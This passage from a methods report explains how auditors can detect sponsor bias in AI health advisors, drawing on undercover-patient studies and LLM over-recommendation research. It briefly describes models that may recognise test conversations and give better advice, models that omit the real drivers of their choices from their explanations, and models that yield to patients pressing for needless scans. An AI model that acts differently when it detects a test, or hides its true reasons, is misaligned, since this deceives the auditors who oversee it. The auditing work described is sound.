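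Timing alone can't show how much a payment change increased the use of a service. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) describes software that helps radiologists find suspicious areas on mammograms. Its use spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001, although large studies found no gain in accuracy. The payment probably helped, but we can't tell from the dates how far the software would have spread without it.

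### Subtracting the other changes

An auditor who uses test patients can keep the patients' needs exactly the same, as researchers do when they send undercover patients to doctors and dentists. But the advisor may change for reasons other than money, most obviously because its developer has made it more cautious. Difference-in-differences is a method for removing such changes. The auditor measures the change in the service that someone now profits from and subtracts the change in a control service from which nobody profits:

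effect = (sponsored service after − before) − (control service after − before)

Suppose an auditor has been sending an AI advisor the same back-pain cases for months, counting how often it suggests an MRI and how often it suggests a free nurse helpline. A chain of imaging centres then begins to sponsor the advisor. If the advisor had simply become more cautious, it should suggest both more often. A rise in MRI suggestions alone would suggest bias towards the sponsor, since nobody earns money from the helpline.

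| Advisor suggests | Month before | Month after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back MRI | 22% | 31% | +9 |
| Free nurse helpline | 18% | 22% | +4 |
| Difference | | | +5 |

With a simple before-and-after comparison, the auditor would have attributed all 9 points to the sponsor. With this method, the auditor attributes 4 of them to general caution, leaving 5. The subtraction also adds uncertainty. With 1,000 separate conversations behind each of the four percentages, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.2 to 10.2 points, so the auditor couldn't rule out zero. With 2,000 conversations behind each, it is 1.3 to 8.7 points.

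The calculation assumes that, without the sponsor, both suggestions would have risen by the same number of points. The auditor can't observe that, but she can look at the earlier months. If MRI suggestions were already gaining 2 points a month on the helpline, part of the 5 points comes from that earlier trend. She needs to start collecting answers long before a sponsor appears, because the company may have withdrawn the old version by the time she learns of the sponsor.

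She also needs a placebo outcome, because Dranove and Wehner's result shows that a wrong method can look convincing. She could repeat the calculation for hearing tests in patients with ringing ears, using the same helpline as the control, as long as no sponsor sells hearing tests. The result should be close to zero. If hearing tests also rise by 5 points relative to the helpline, the developer has probably made the advisor recommend tests more often in general, and the helpline was a poor control. The MRI result would then not be evidence of steering.

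In studies of real patients, an advisor's users may change at the same time as the advisor. Dialysis and surgery for broken hips would be good placebo outcomes in billing records, because an advisor can hardly affect how many people need them. If hip repairs rise among an advisor's users after it gains a sponsor, the users have probably become older or frailer. Randomising access to the advisor, as a hospital trial in Sichuan did, would avoid this problem, but it would measure the effect of the whole advisor, not just the sponsor.

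The caesarean study suggests two more checks. First, the bias should be strongest where the sponsor can earn the most, so the auditor can send pairs of patients who are identical except that one has generous private insurance and the other has none. An honest advisor may mention scans less often to someone who would have to pay for them, so a gap is suspicious mainly if it widens when the sponsorship begins. Second, Gruber and Owings found that caesareans responded as strongly when birth rates rose as when they fell, so the auditor can also check what happens when the sponsor's contract ends. If MRI suggestions drop back to their old level, few innocent explanations will fit the timing of both the rise and the fall.

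### What breaks the design

Companies often release several changes at once. Suppose the imaging chain's sponsorship begins on the same day as a new model and a revised safety policy. The new model may have more information about MRI, which would raise MRI suggestions but not helpline suggestions, and the difference would look like steering. If another company offers the same new model without a sponsor, the auditor can send it the same cases and see whether its MRI suggestions rise too. Without that comparison, she can show that the advice changed but can't tell why.

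The timing of a sponsorship can cause a similar false positive. An imaging chain might start sponsoring an advisor just after a new guideline recommends a scan it sells for more patients. Even an unbiased advisor would then suggest more scans, just as honest surgeons perform more hip operations in a town where more people have worn hips. Unsponsored advisors are a useful second control because they should respond to the same guideline.

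This method requires the contract's date, which an auditor won't have if the contract is undisclosed, as Practice Fusion's with Purdue was. She could instead search her records for sudden jumps, but if she checks 50 services every week for a year, she makes 2,600 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 130 would look significant by chance. A stricter threshold would remove most of these false alarms but would also miss many small biases. A jump found this way is a reason to ask the company about its contracts, and she should repeat the test on new conversations before accusing anyone.

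Even when a company publicly announces a sponsor, it may have biased its advisor on a different date. If it biases the advisor in March and announces the sponsor in May, an auditor who compares April with June will find no change.

Steering can also change how often a chatbot suggests the control service. Chatbots tend to give a few suggestions per answer, so an added MRI may replace the helpline. If MRI suggestions rise by 5 points and helpline suggestions fall by 3 as a result, the difference is 8 points, which overstates the increase in MRI suggestions. The auditor should report both changes as well as the difference.

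A company that knows which services an auditor tracks can shift its AI advisor's bias to other services. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated hospitals that could raise their income in several ways, such as recording patients as sicker than they were. When audits stopped that practice, the simulated hospitals more than doubled their selection of easy patients. The researchers had programmed the hospitals to respond to incentives, so the simulation illustrates the risk but doesn't measure it in real companies. An auditor can reduce the risk by keeping her list of services secret and periodically changing part of it, while keeping enough of the old cases to compare results from month to month.

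## Undercover patients with known needs

Researchers who send undercover patients to doctors can create the change they want to study, rather than wait for a natural experiment such as a fall in the birth rate or a government redrawing its payment areas. They train someone to present the same complaint in the same words to many doctors, and they decide in advance what care the complaint calls for. If they also vary one detail at random, such as whether the doctor stands to earn anything, they can attribute to that detail any difference in advice that is larger than chance would explain.

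Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, point out that using undercover patients removes the case-mix problem, because every doctor sees the same case. The researcher also knows what is wrong with the patient, which someone observing a real consultation does not. In Nairobi, for example, researchers found doctors who mistook a heart attack for pneumonia and gave antibiotics instead of aspirin, so they misdiagnosed, undertreated and overtreated the patient. A billing record would have shown pneumonia treated with an antibiotic, which nobody would have questioned.

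### One patient, 180 dentists

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a man in his twenties to 180 dentists drawn at random from the 865 in the canton of Zurich. He had a spot of decay between two teeth that had not gone deeper than the enamel, which Swiss guidelines advise against filling. Four dentists examined him for the study, and each independently concluded that he should just keep brushing and have the spot checked in a year. He took the same X-ray to every visit and asked for a check-up.

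Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling, at an average price of 535 Swiss francs (about $550). These dentists recommended between one and six fillings each, in at least 13 different teeth overall. A dentist who was merely cautious about early decay would have chosen the spot on the X-ray. The patient also had two even smaller spots and a harmless shadow under an old filling, but caution can't easily explain 13 different teeth, whereas carelessness or greed could.

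The researchers dressed the patient in either a good suit and an expensive watch or cheap clothes and an old backpack. On half of the visits, he mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free opinions. When he mentioned the website, 27% of dentists recommended fillings, whichever outfit he wore. When he didn't, 38% recommended them to the man with the backpack and 20% to the man in the suit. The paper offers several explanations for this gap, which is perhaps surprising because the richer-looking patient could probably afford more treatment, but it doesn't settle on one.

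The study's closest evidence of a financial motive is its data on waiting times. Dentists who recommended fillings could offer an appointment within 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others, which would make sense if they were trying to fill empty slots. But the researchers couldn't assign empty slots at random, and a bad dentist may both have few patients and misread X-rays. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that diagnostic error could explain part of their results.

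Nearly any dentist who sold this patient a filling would have made money for the practice. Without a comparison group of dentists who had nothing to gain, the study can't show how much of the 28%, if any, was due to the profit motive. A small change to the script could have created such a group by having the patient tell half of the dentists that a relative in another town would do any work he needed.

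### Switching the profit off

Two studies in Beijing used this kind of script. Hospitals there could sell drugs at a 15% markup, and doctors' bonuses often depended on hospital revenue. So a doctor could expect to gain if the patient bought the prescribed drugs at the hospital, but usually not if the patient bought them elsewhere.

*Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions* (Lu, 2014) analysed 196 visits to leading hospitals. Lu and an assistant posed as relatives of a man who lived in another region, which is a common kind of visit in China. In one of her two cases, the man had diabetes, high blood pressure and slightly raised triglycerides, a type of blood fat. He needed drugs for diabetes and blood pressure, but guidelines advised against drugs for triglycerides at that level. She randomly varied whether he had government insurance and whether he would buy the drugs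 at the hospital or near his home.

| Patient's insurance | Where he would buy the drugs | Doctors prescribing the unneeded drug | Monthly cost of the needed drugs (both cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured | Hospital | 64% | 425 yuan |
| Uninsured | Hospital | 40% | 299 yuan |
| Insured | Near home | 28% | 325 yuan |
| Uninsured | Near home | 40% | 307 yuan |

Insured patients got noticeably more expensive prescriptions than uninsured patients only when the doctor could profit. If doctors had chosen better drugs for people who could afford them, a similar gap would have appeared among patients who planned to buy their drugs near home.

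In Lu's study, 28% of doctors prescribed a drug the patient didn't need even when they had nothing to gain, whether from habit, ignorance or a wish to satisfy a worried relative. When the patient was insured and planned to buy at the hospital, 64% did. If Lu had tested only those patients, she might have blamed the profit motive for all of the unnecessary prescriptions, but it accounts for about 36 of the 64 points. With only 25 visits in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 36-point difference runs from about 10 to 62 points.

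Currie, Lin and Meng (2012), in *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand*, trained 15 students to describe a mild cold and sent them on 300 visits to 60 hospitals. Chinese guidelines call for evidence of a bacterial infection before a doctor prescribes antibiotics, and the students' symptoms provided none. Doctors still prescribed antibiotics in 63% of ordinary visits. In other visits, the student mentioned after the examination that a sister-in-law worked at a drugstore and could offer a discount. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 12% of those visits and prescribed none from the stronger class.

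The study also tested whether doctors were giving patients what they seemed to want. Some students began by giving the doctor a cheap pen. If doctors thought these students wanted antibiotics and wished to return the favour, they should have prescribed them more often. Instead, the prescription rate fell from 63% to 50%, though the drop was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for differences between the students. When students said they had read that people with simple colds shouldn't take antibiotics, the rate was 43%.

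Removing the profit eliminated 52 of the 63 points in this study, a much larger share than in Lu's. The share of needless care that profit explains evidently depends on the condition and setting, so nobody can use the Beijing figures to work out how many of the Zurich fillings were motivated by profit.

Both cues can change more than the doctor's financial incentive to prescribe. Lu points out that a student who mentions a discount also sounds short of money, and a considerate doctor might drop the antibiotic to save her the expense. A doctor who expects no sale may also lose interest in the patient. About a third of the doctors who prescribed drugs in ordinary visits explained how to take them, but none did when the student planned to buy elsewhere.

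Currie and colleagues criticise an earlier version of Lu's study because its two testers sometimes saw the same doctor within a week, and its results were no longer significant without those visits. In the published version, Lu compares visits to the same doctor. Of 22 comparisons of drug costs, 15 support her main result and 4 go against it.

### What undercover patients can't test

An undercover patient can present only a few conditions and cannot, for example, fake a broken leg. Kwan and colleagues note that researchers have not validated the method for repeated visits to the same doctor. The Zurich study tested 180 dentists with only one patient. *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China*, the 2014 journal version of the study by Currie and colleagues, limits its conclusion about financial incentives to young and healthy patients.

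Researchers also need cases with a clear right answer, which excludes the ambiguous ones where a careful seller would do most of his persuading. And they can't ethically send out a patient who needs a filling, because a dentist might leave the tooth untreated. But patients who need nothing can't expose overselling that begins with undertreatment. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows with a mathematical model that a dishonest expert may start with a cheap repair he knows will fail, because the client is then likely to come back to him for the expensive one.

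Doctors may also behave differently if they suspect a test. When researchers warned private clinics in a Chinese city that undercover patients were coming, their doctors became less likely to prescribe, according to *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior*. An audit that doctors recognise would therefore underestimate the problem, though doctors identified very few of the actors in an Indian validation study that Kwan and colleagues describe.

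Finally, the "known need" is itself an expert judgement. In Zurich, 50 dentists disagreed with the study's four, though the guidelines support the four. The study also had a check that few audits have, a second X-ray after the last visit, which showed that the decay had not advanced.

### Written patients and a new profit switch

Testing an AI advisor removes several of these limits. The Zurich team emailed more than 6,000 people to find a suitable patient and then paid 16,671 francs in examination fees. An auditor of an AI advisor can write a case in minutes and present it thousands of times for almost nothing. She can include patients who urgently need care, because nobody goes untreated if the advice is bad. Researchers have already given 41 models cases in which the patient needs no treatment.

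The auditor needs many different patients, however, because she is judging one advisor rather than 180. A thousand conversations about the same sore back would give her a very precise measure of the advisor's advice on that back, but little information about its advice on sore knees.

The auditor can also vary whether the advisor's sponsor would profit from a scan. Suppose Northgate Imaging sponsors the advisor. The auditor writes two messages from the patient with two weeks of back pain and no red flags. In one, the patient adds that her insurance covers scans only at Northgate, and in the other, only at the county hospital. The price and symptoms are the same, so neither patient sounds poorer, as the students with the discount did. An unbiased but cautious advisor might suggest too many scans, but it should suggest them equally often to both patients. If it suggests more to the Northgate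 patient, general caution can't explain the difference.

This switch can fail to reveal a bias that it would reveal in a doctor. A doctor knows when he will be paid and can adjust his advice. A company might train its model to favour MRIs in general, or instruct it to mention them whenever a user's back hurts. The advisor would then recommend scans to both patients, and the auditor would find no difference in the advice. To detect that bias, she also has to send the same messages to an unsponsored reference advisor.

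### A test fixed in advance

An auditor who can run thousands of conversations could be suspected of rewriting her cases until one makes the company look bad. She can guard against that suspicion by committing to the cases and the analysis before she starts. Gillani and Baig (2026) provide a good example in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, although they studied which doctor an AI recommends rather than how much care it recommends.

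The researchers generated 3,024 sets of five invented family doctors. Each doctor's rating, fee, years of experience and other details varied randomly and independently, and the names suggested different genders and ethnicities. The researchers asked seven language models to choose one doctor from each set for a described patient, and further runs changed the format or repeated the question. They collected 40,068 usable answers in total.

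Because the details varied independently, the effect of each one is easy to isolate. Raising a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5 increased the chance of a recommendation by 31.4 percentage points, and raising the fee from $90 to $190 reduced it by 20.0. A female name added 2.5 points. Since each extra dollar lowered the chance by about 0.2 points, a female name had the same effect as a discount of 2.5 / 0.2, or about $12.50 a visit. An auditor could express a sponsor's influence in dollars in the same way.

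The models mentioned gender or ethnicity in at most 0.03% of the reasons they gave, though both affected their choices. An auditor who asks an advisor why it suggested a scan may therefore learn nothing about the sponsor.

Before the main tests, Gillani and Baig set their hypotheses, their rules for excluding answers and a margin of 1.5 points within which they would treat a difference as negligible. They also computed a hash of the design, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They mention no public registration, so readers have to trust them about the timing. An auditor who expects a dispute should register her plan and publish the hash before she begins. The hash doesn't reveal the cases, so she can keep them secret from the company and later prove that she didn't change them.

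The researchers also tested their analysis on simulated answers with planted biases, and it found those biases and no others. In another check, two names that suggest the same gender and ethnicity did not do equally well, so some of the apparent effect of ethnicity may come from particular names. Similarly, if the training data include a lot of praise for Northgate, even an unsponsored model may suggest it more often. The auditor should therefore include several other imaging companies that don't sponsor the advisor.

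Gillani and Baig told the models to choose a doctor, and the models declined in only 0.39% of cases. An audit of overuse would need to make one major change and leave the advisor free to recommend no care.

### Problems that doctors don't pose

A model can answer the same question differently each time. Gillani and Baig put some of their questions to each model five times. The most consistent model gave its most common answer 99% of the time, and the least consistent only 73%. Developers can set a model's randomness to zero, but ordinary users don't get that version, so an auditor should use the product's normal settings. The auditor also shouldn't count 50 replies to one case as 50 independent cases. Gillani and Baig allowed for this by grouping the answers to each set of doctors when they calculated their margins of error.

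**Unrealistic patients.** According to Kwan and colleagues, even actors describe their symptoms more clearly than many real patients do. Written cases can be less realistic still. Few people with a sore back would volunteer that they have no fever, no history of cancer and no bladder trouble. An auditor who includes those facts makes the message sound like an exam question, but if she leaves them out, an honest advisor may sensibly suggest a check-up and look biased.

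Lu's testers dealt with this by memorising answers to the likely questions and giving them only if the doctor asked. An auditor can do the same by having a second language model play the patient from a fixed list of facts.

The style of a message can also affect the results. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, collected topics from 20 people, including mental health patients and clinicians, and had a language model turn them into questions in 48 writing styles. Other models then judged whether each answer told the patient to seek medical care. In one judge's ratings, vaguely written questions got this advice more often than detailed ones. Another judge's ratings of the same answers showed the opposite, and both results were statistically significant. The judges were small models, and better ones may agree more often, but an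 auditor who used only one of them could have published either conclusion. She can keep style from creating a false difference by sending every version of a message with both the Northgate and the county hospital wording, and she should use more than one judge to rate the replies.

An auditor will underestimate the bias if the model or the company behind it recognises the test and the advice improves as a result, as she would with doctors who knew that undercover patients were coming. A model may have learned what test questions look like, and a company can notice an account that reports back pain 200 times in an afternoon. The auditor can make the test harder to detect by spreading the conversations over many accounts and weeks and by adapting messages that real patients have agreed to share.

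She can also measure the effect of recognition directly by borrowing the idea of the warned clinics. In a random half of the conversations, the patient mentions that she is helping to evaluate the advisor. If the advisor suggests a scan in 31% of the conversations without this warning and 22% of those with it, it evidently responds to signs of a test, and the auditor should worry that her other cases are recognizable as tests too. Equal rates would be some reassurance but not proof, because a model may be unaffected by an open announcement and still respond to subtler signs.

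Reusing the same frozen cases makes this worse over time, because once the cases are public they can end up in the training data of later models. The auditor should keep some cases unpublished and check whether the advisor does better on the published ones.

Auditors usually test a model through its developer interface because it is easy to automate. The app that patients use may add its own instructions, web searches, the user's location, memories of earlier conversations and advertising. An audit of the developer interface would miss a sponsor's influence that exists only in the app, just as the opioid menu existed only inside Practice Fusion's software.

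Gillani and Baig's own work shows how hard such differences are to interpret. Their main test covered six small open models and GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. They also tested four newer Claude models from Anthropic on 50 sets of doctors, but inside a coding tool and with different settings. The Claude models chose doctors with East Asian names 31 to 36% of the time and those with White names 12 to 19% of the time, a pattern that did not appear in the main test. The models, the coding tool or chance could explain this pattern, and the researchers kept these results out of their main analysis.

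An auditor who relies on the developer interface should therefore put a sample of her cases through the app by hand. With 100 conversations in the app and 100 through the interface, she would notice if the app suggested scans twice as often as the interface did, but she could easily miss a difference of 5 percentage points.

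## How much ordinary chatbots over-recommend without being paid to

An auditor who finds that an AI advisor suggests too many scans needs to know how many it would suggest without a sponsor. Researchers have repeatedly found that language models with no known sponsor recommend more care than doctors do, although the excess varies greatly with the model and the question.

Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024) found an early example of this pattern in *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, which tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on notes from a San Francisco emergency department. For each of three decisions (admission to hospital, X-rays or other imaging, and antibiotics), they picked 5,000 visits in which the patient had received the care and 5,000 in which the patient had not. The models read the history and examination findings from the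 first doctor's note and judged whether the patient needed the care.

| Decision | GPT-3.5 recommended it to patients who did not get it | GPT-4 recommended it to patients who did not get it | GPT-4 withheld it from patients who did get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 93% | 76% | 0.3% |
| Imaging | 87% | 54% | 10% |
| Antibiotics | 79% | 14% | 37% |

GPT-3.5 recommended nearly every service to nearly every patient. GPT-4 was more selective about imaging and recommended antibiotics too rarely. Because one model can evidently over-recommend hospital admission while under-recommending antibiotics, an auditor can't assume that its excess on one service applies to the others. In another sample with the hospital's real mix of patients, GPT-4's advice on imaging matched what had actually happened in 74% of visits, compared with 79% for a doctor in training.

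### Three times the doctor's bill

Both of those models are now obsolete. In a 2026 study in NEJM AI, Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel and colleagues tested 24 newer systems and measured the excess in dollars. According to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026), they used 200 anonymised notes on outpatient and emergency visits from the public MTSamples collection. Each system wrote its own care plan. Separate language models then extracted the orders from the AI's plan and the treating physician's, and priced both at 2026 Medicare rates.

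Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) found that care plans from 20 general-purpose models cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for physicians' plans. The models' individual averages ranged from $209, more than twice the physicians' figure, to $599. Tests accounted for just under half of the gap, at $176 for the models and $71 for the physicians, and extra referrals to specialists contributed about as much. Plans from systems built specifically for medicine were no cheaper.

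Most of the additional testing came in the 133 of 200 visits where the physician had ordered no tests. Depending on the model, the AI added tests in 45 to 79% of those visits. The added tests were mostly routine blood work, such as blood counts, thyroid tests and cholesterol panels. When the researchers told the models to be careful with money, or even extremely unwilling to spend it, costs fell but stayed above the physicians'.

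Aran and colleagues compare this to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. The two are similar, but comparing prices doesn't show whether the extra tests come from caution or from a habit of ordering every available test. Some of the additions were also good ideas, since nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines and included something the physician had left out.

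An auditor would have trouble using blood tests to detect an advisor sponsored by a laboratory company, because unsponsored models already add these tests by default. A high rate of blood tests would therefore provide almost no evidence of sponsorship.

### Sending people to hospital who could stay at home

A chatbot can also recommend too much care by over-triaging, which means sending someone to more urgent care than they need. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenEvidence on 960 prompts based on 30 clinical scenarios. The right level of care was clear in half of the prompts. In those clear cases, OpenEvidence sent 68.0% of patients who could safely have stayed at home to a higher level of care. It under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies.

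OpenEvidence sells advertising to drug makers, so it isn't a clean example of an unsponsored advisor. But in an earlier test on the same cases, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health over-triaged 64.8% of the patients who could have stayed at home. Drug makers also have no obvious reason to pay for emergency visits, so advertising probably isn't needed to explain either figure.

The two systems differ much more in the care they miss, since ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. An auditor who treated missed care as a sign of clinical error rather than bias would therefore suspect OpenEvidence more than ChatGPT Health, even though OpenEvidence is much safer in an emergency. Defensive caution could explain OpenEvidence's mostly one-sided errors just as well as bias could.

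*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with physicians on whether to recommend self-care, a clinic visit, and tests or referrals. The physicians rarely withheld needed care or escalated needlessly. Most models escalated needlessly more often than the physicians, but they differed a good deal from one another.

### Patients who insist

Patients often ask for a particular test, and some keep asking. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this in October 2025 with 19 models playing an emergency doctor. Another model played a patient who wanted one of three things that guidelines advise against: a CT scan for a typical migraine, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or opioids for a back strained three days earlier. The researchers gave the doctor model the relevant guideline and told it to be empathetic and faithful to the evidence. The patient kept pressing for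 the request over ten exchanges, even when the doctor refused.

Across 1,425 conversations, the models agreed to 44.0% of requests for the CT scan, 37.9% for antibiotics and 27.2% for opioids. Agreement varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 mini refused every request, while Mistral Medium 3.1 agreed to every one. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused every request for opioids or antibiotics but agreed to the CT scan in 13 of 25 conversations. With so few conversations, its true rate for the CT scan could be anywhere from about 34 to 70%. Whether the patient pleaded, argued or cited a medical journal made almost no difference.

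Three other models judged whether the doctor model had given in. Two physicians checked 95 of the conversations and agreed with these judges almost perfectly, so the counts are probably sound. But every simulated patient demanded the treatment, so the study doesn't show how often the models would have suggested a scan without being asked. It also has no comparison with human doctors, and some emergency doctors would surely give in by the tenth request.

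Peng and colleagues suggest that models resist opioids more because addiction and overdose are vivid harms that appear often in their training data, whereas the harms of a needless scan are diffuse and delayed. The chatbot logs from China fit this explanation, since the chatbot attached warnings to antibiotics but hardly ever to tests. If this explanation is right, unsponsored models will most often over-recommend scans and other services whose harms are hard to see. Sponsors could also easily promote these services without anyone objecting.

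### Excess advice and refusal to commit

A model can depart from a guideline without recommending too much care. In *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) compared answers from 35 models with all 142 recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that grades screening tests, preventive drugs and counselling. In a typical question, a 70-year-old man who had smoked asked whether to have a scan for a bulge in his main artery. They tested 28 models in 2025 and 10 in 2026, including three from the previous year.

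The best model agreed with the task force on 67% of questions in 2025 and 88% in 2026, while the worst agreed on 45% and 50%. In most of the disagreements, the models avoided a definite answer, for example by telling the user to discuss it with a doctor. The best 2026 model disagreed on 17 of 139 questions, so it recommended unwanted care on at most 12% of them, and probably far fewer. Asking models to reason step by step raised the highest agreement to 96%.

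The overall score is also a poor measure of overuse because the task force advises against a service in only 22 of the 142 recommendations. A model could approve all 22 services and still score 85%, so an auditor would want separate results for them. In another 58 recommendations, the task force finds too little evidence to decide, and a model that declines to commit may be giving the right answer. Another language model scored the answers, without human raters.

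"Ask your doctor" is not quite neutral either, because it can lead to a paid visit. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) found that 95% of answers to patients and relatives who asked about mental health advised consulting a professional. A hospital group that sponsored one of these models could hardly raise that figure, so it would have to make the advice more specific, for example by naming a clinic or suggesting an appointment this week. An auditor who checked only whether the answer mentioned a professional would miss the change.

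Flathers and colleagues gave 41 models from eight developers 19 written cases, each in three versions told by a clinician, a relative and the patient. In two of the cases, the patient probably needed no treatment. One was under ordinary stress, and the other was grieving normally for a spouse who had died three weeks earlier. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models named an average of 1.6 interventions for the stressed person and 5.0 for the bereaved one, compared with 11.8 across all the cases.

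So the models do hold back when little is wrong, and their ratings of treatments also seem to favor doing so. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated "no intervention" above 2.6 for the stressed person, whichever type of treatment was on offer. For the bereaved person, they rated supportive psychotherapy at 2.8 and no therapy at 1.8. Many people would call that preference kind rather than wasteful, and the researchers deliberately set no right answers.

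The figure of 5.0 also needs care because the researchers counted helplines, support organisations and books as interventions if the model recommended them, but did not count general advice such as "try therapy". A grieving widow who received the names of two helplines and three books would be counted as having five interventions, at almost no cost, but she would be counted as having none if the model told her only to start therapy.

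Asking about apps can prompt a chatbot to recommend one. When the models could suggest anything, they recommended the meditation app Headspace to the stressed person in 6.5% of answers. When asked whether there were any apps they would recommend, they named it in 84%, although they could have answered no. Headspace and its competitor Calm came up for all 19 cases. The apps' fame could produce this pattern, which resembles paid promotion, and Flathers and colleagues say their design can't separate the two.

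### Evidence of restraint

In some tests, models have recommended few unnecessary services. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) describes a study in which Israeli researchers gave six leading models hundreds of scenarios based on Choosing Wisely recommendations. The models advised against the unnecessary service in 94.6% of cases and wrongly advised against a necessary one in 0.6%. They did worse where doctors disagree: they recommended needless electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, in 28.3% of answers about low-risk patients, and needless thyroid ultrasounds in 42.8% of answers about small lumps found by chance. On identical cases, the rate of unnecessary testing ranged from below 10% to 80%, depending on the chatbot.

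Models can reject 95% of unnecessary services and still write care plans that cost three times as much as a doctor's, probably because the two tasks differ. A Choosing Wisely scenario concerns a single well-publicised warning, so the answer was very likely in the model's training data. A request for a care plan encourages the model to list services, and there may be no published warning about a particular blood test it adds. An auditor who tested only famous examples of waste would conclude that the models recommend little unnecessary care and would miss most of what they add.

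Models also do well when they have to choose among services. Abdulnour (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, compared seven models with physicians who had answered an earlier survey about which preventive services to prioritise for two patients in a short or a long visit. Several models were more selective than the physicians and did better on a measure of life-years gained. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites reports that models outperform physicians in cost-conscious choice of tests, and mentions an AI "diagnostic orchestrator" that improved accuracy at lower cost. These results show that AI can be economical, but an auditor can't infer from them what a chatbot does when a worried person types in symptoms and nobody has mentioned time or money.

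A chatbot's advice can remove some low-value tests while adding others. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes an experiment in two Nigerian clinics, where health workers could revise their plans after reading a model's feedback. The revised plans dropped malaria tests that would have come back negative, but added tests for urinary infections and anaemia without detecting significantly more of these conditions. Physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement in the revised plans, but academic physicians who later read the notes preferred them, perhaps because they looked more thorough.

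### Doctors as a yardstick

Several of these comparisons treat the doctor's decision as the right answer. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their patients may not have received the best care. Doctors also order unnecessary services, as the Palo Alto chart reviews found, and they miss things. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) showed two small models' advice on 17 cancer patients to the specialists treating them. In seven cases, one model suggested more examinations instead of a clear treatment, which could be overuse. In another case, the other model's advice mentioned a scan finding that nobody had followed up, and the specialists changed their plan.

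Suppose doctors order 30 tests for 100 patients. Six of these are needless, and the doctors miss 5 other tests that patients needed. A model recommends 60 tests, including all 29 that were needed. The other 31 are needless, which is 25 more than the doctors ordered. The model's 30 extra tests therefore overstate how much more wasteful it is than the doctors and slightly understate its total waste.

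Recommending a service also takes less work than ordering it. A doctor who orders a thyroid test has to explain it, read the result and perhaps call the patient about a slightly abnormal value, while a model only has to add a line of text. The $314 in the Aran study is what the plans would have cost if somebody had ordered everything in them, and Aran calls the systems' output suggestions rather than plans of care. Doctors can also wait to see whether a patient improves before they order more, but a model that gets one chance to answer may include every possible step.

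The physicians in that study also had the advantage of having met the patients. A note may not record that a man with chest pain was laughing and had just carried his shopping upstairs. A fairer comparison would have other doctors write plans from the same notes. Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison with their doctor in training, who still recommended less unneeded care than GPT-3.5 and, except for antibiotics, less than GPT-4. So missing information doesn't explain all of the excess, at least in those older models.

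### How far the honest baseline moves

For a famous example of waste, a good model's baseline can be close to zero. For an open-ended care plan, it can be several times what a doctor would order. It also shifts with details that have nothing to do with a sponsor:

| What changes | What the researchers measured | Lower figure | Higher figure | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Gave in to an insistent patient | 17% (GPT-5) | 47% (GPT-5 mini) | Peng and colleagues |
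| The instruction | Recommended imaging to patients who had none | 37% (only if "absolutely required") | 54% (no such limit) | Williams and colleagues |
| The clinical detail | Over-triaged patients who could stay at home | 58% (with objective data) | 79% (symptoms only) | Jia and colleagues |
| The person asking | Recommended a drug for binge eating | 18% (patient) | 92% (clinician) | Flathers and colleagues |

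The last row combines two effects, because the clinician's message named the diagnosis and the patient's mostly described symptoms. All four differences are larger than the 5-point effect left after subtracting the control service in the imaging-chain example. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini are too different for either to serve as the reference advisor for the other, even though they come from the same developer. An auditor who used GPT-5 mini as the reference for GPT-5 could miss a large bias, and if she swapped them, she could accuse an honest company.

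Newer models are not reliably more restrained. The best scores on preventive care rose by 21 points in a year, but Peng and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's age and its resistance to pressure. GPT-4.1 nano gave in 9% of the time, compared with 47% for the newer GPT-5 mini. An auditor who measured the baseline last year therefore can't assume that it has since fallen, or that a sponsor caused any rise.

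The same model can be much steadier. The three models that Johnson and Gaissmaier tested in both 2025 and 2026 agreed with the task force at about the same rate each time, which suggests that a frozen version could serve as a reference advisor for at least a year. But frozen versions are hard to get. Developers had withdrawn some of the 2025 models before the second test, and only five of the 41 models in the mental health audit came in a version with a fixed date.

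## A randomised chatbot trial in a Sichuan hospital

Most tests of ordinary chatbots examine only the advice. A chatbot that over-recommends may still have little effect on anyone's care, because a patient may ignore a suggested blood test or her doctor may refuse to order it. Chen and colleagues traced the effects of one chatbot's advice in the records of a public hospital in Sichuan, in south-western China. Their trial shows how much of a bias in advice remains in what doctors order, although they were not looking for a sponsor's influence.

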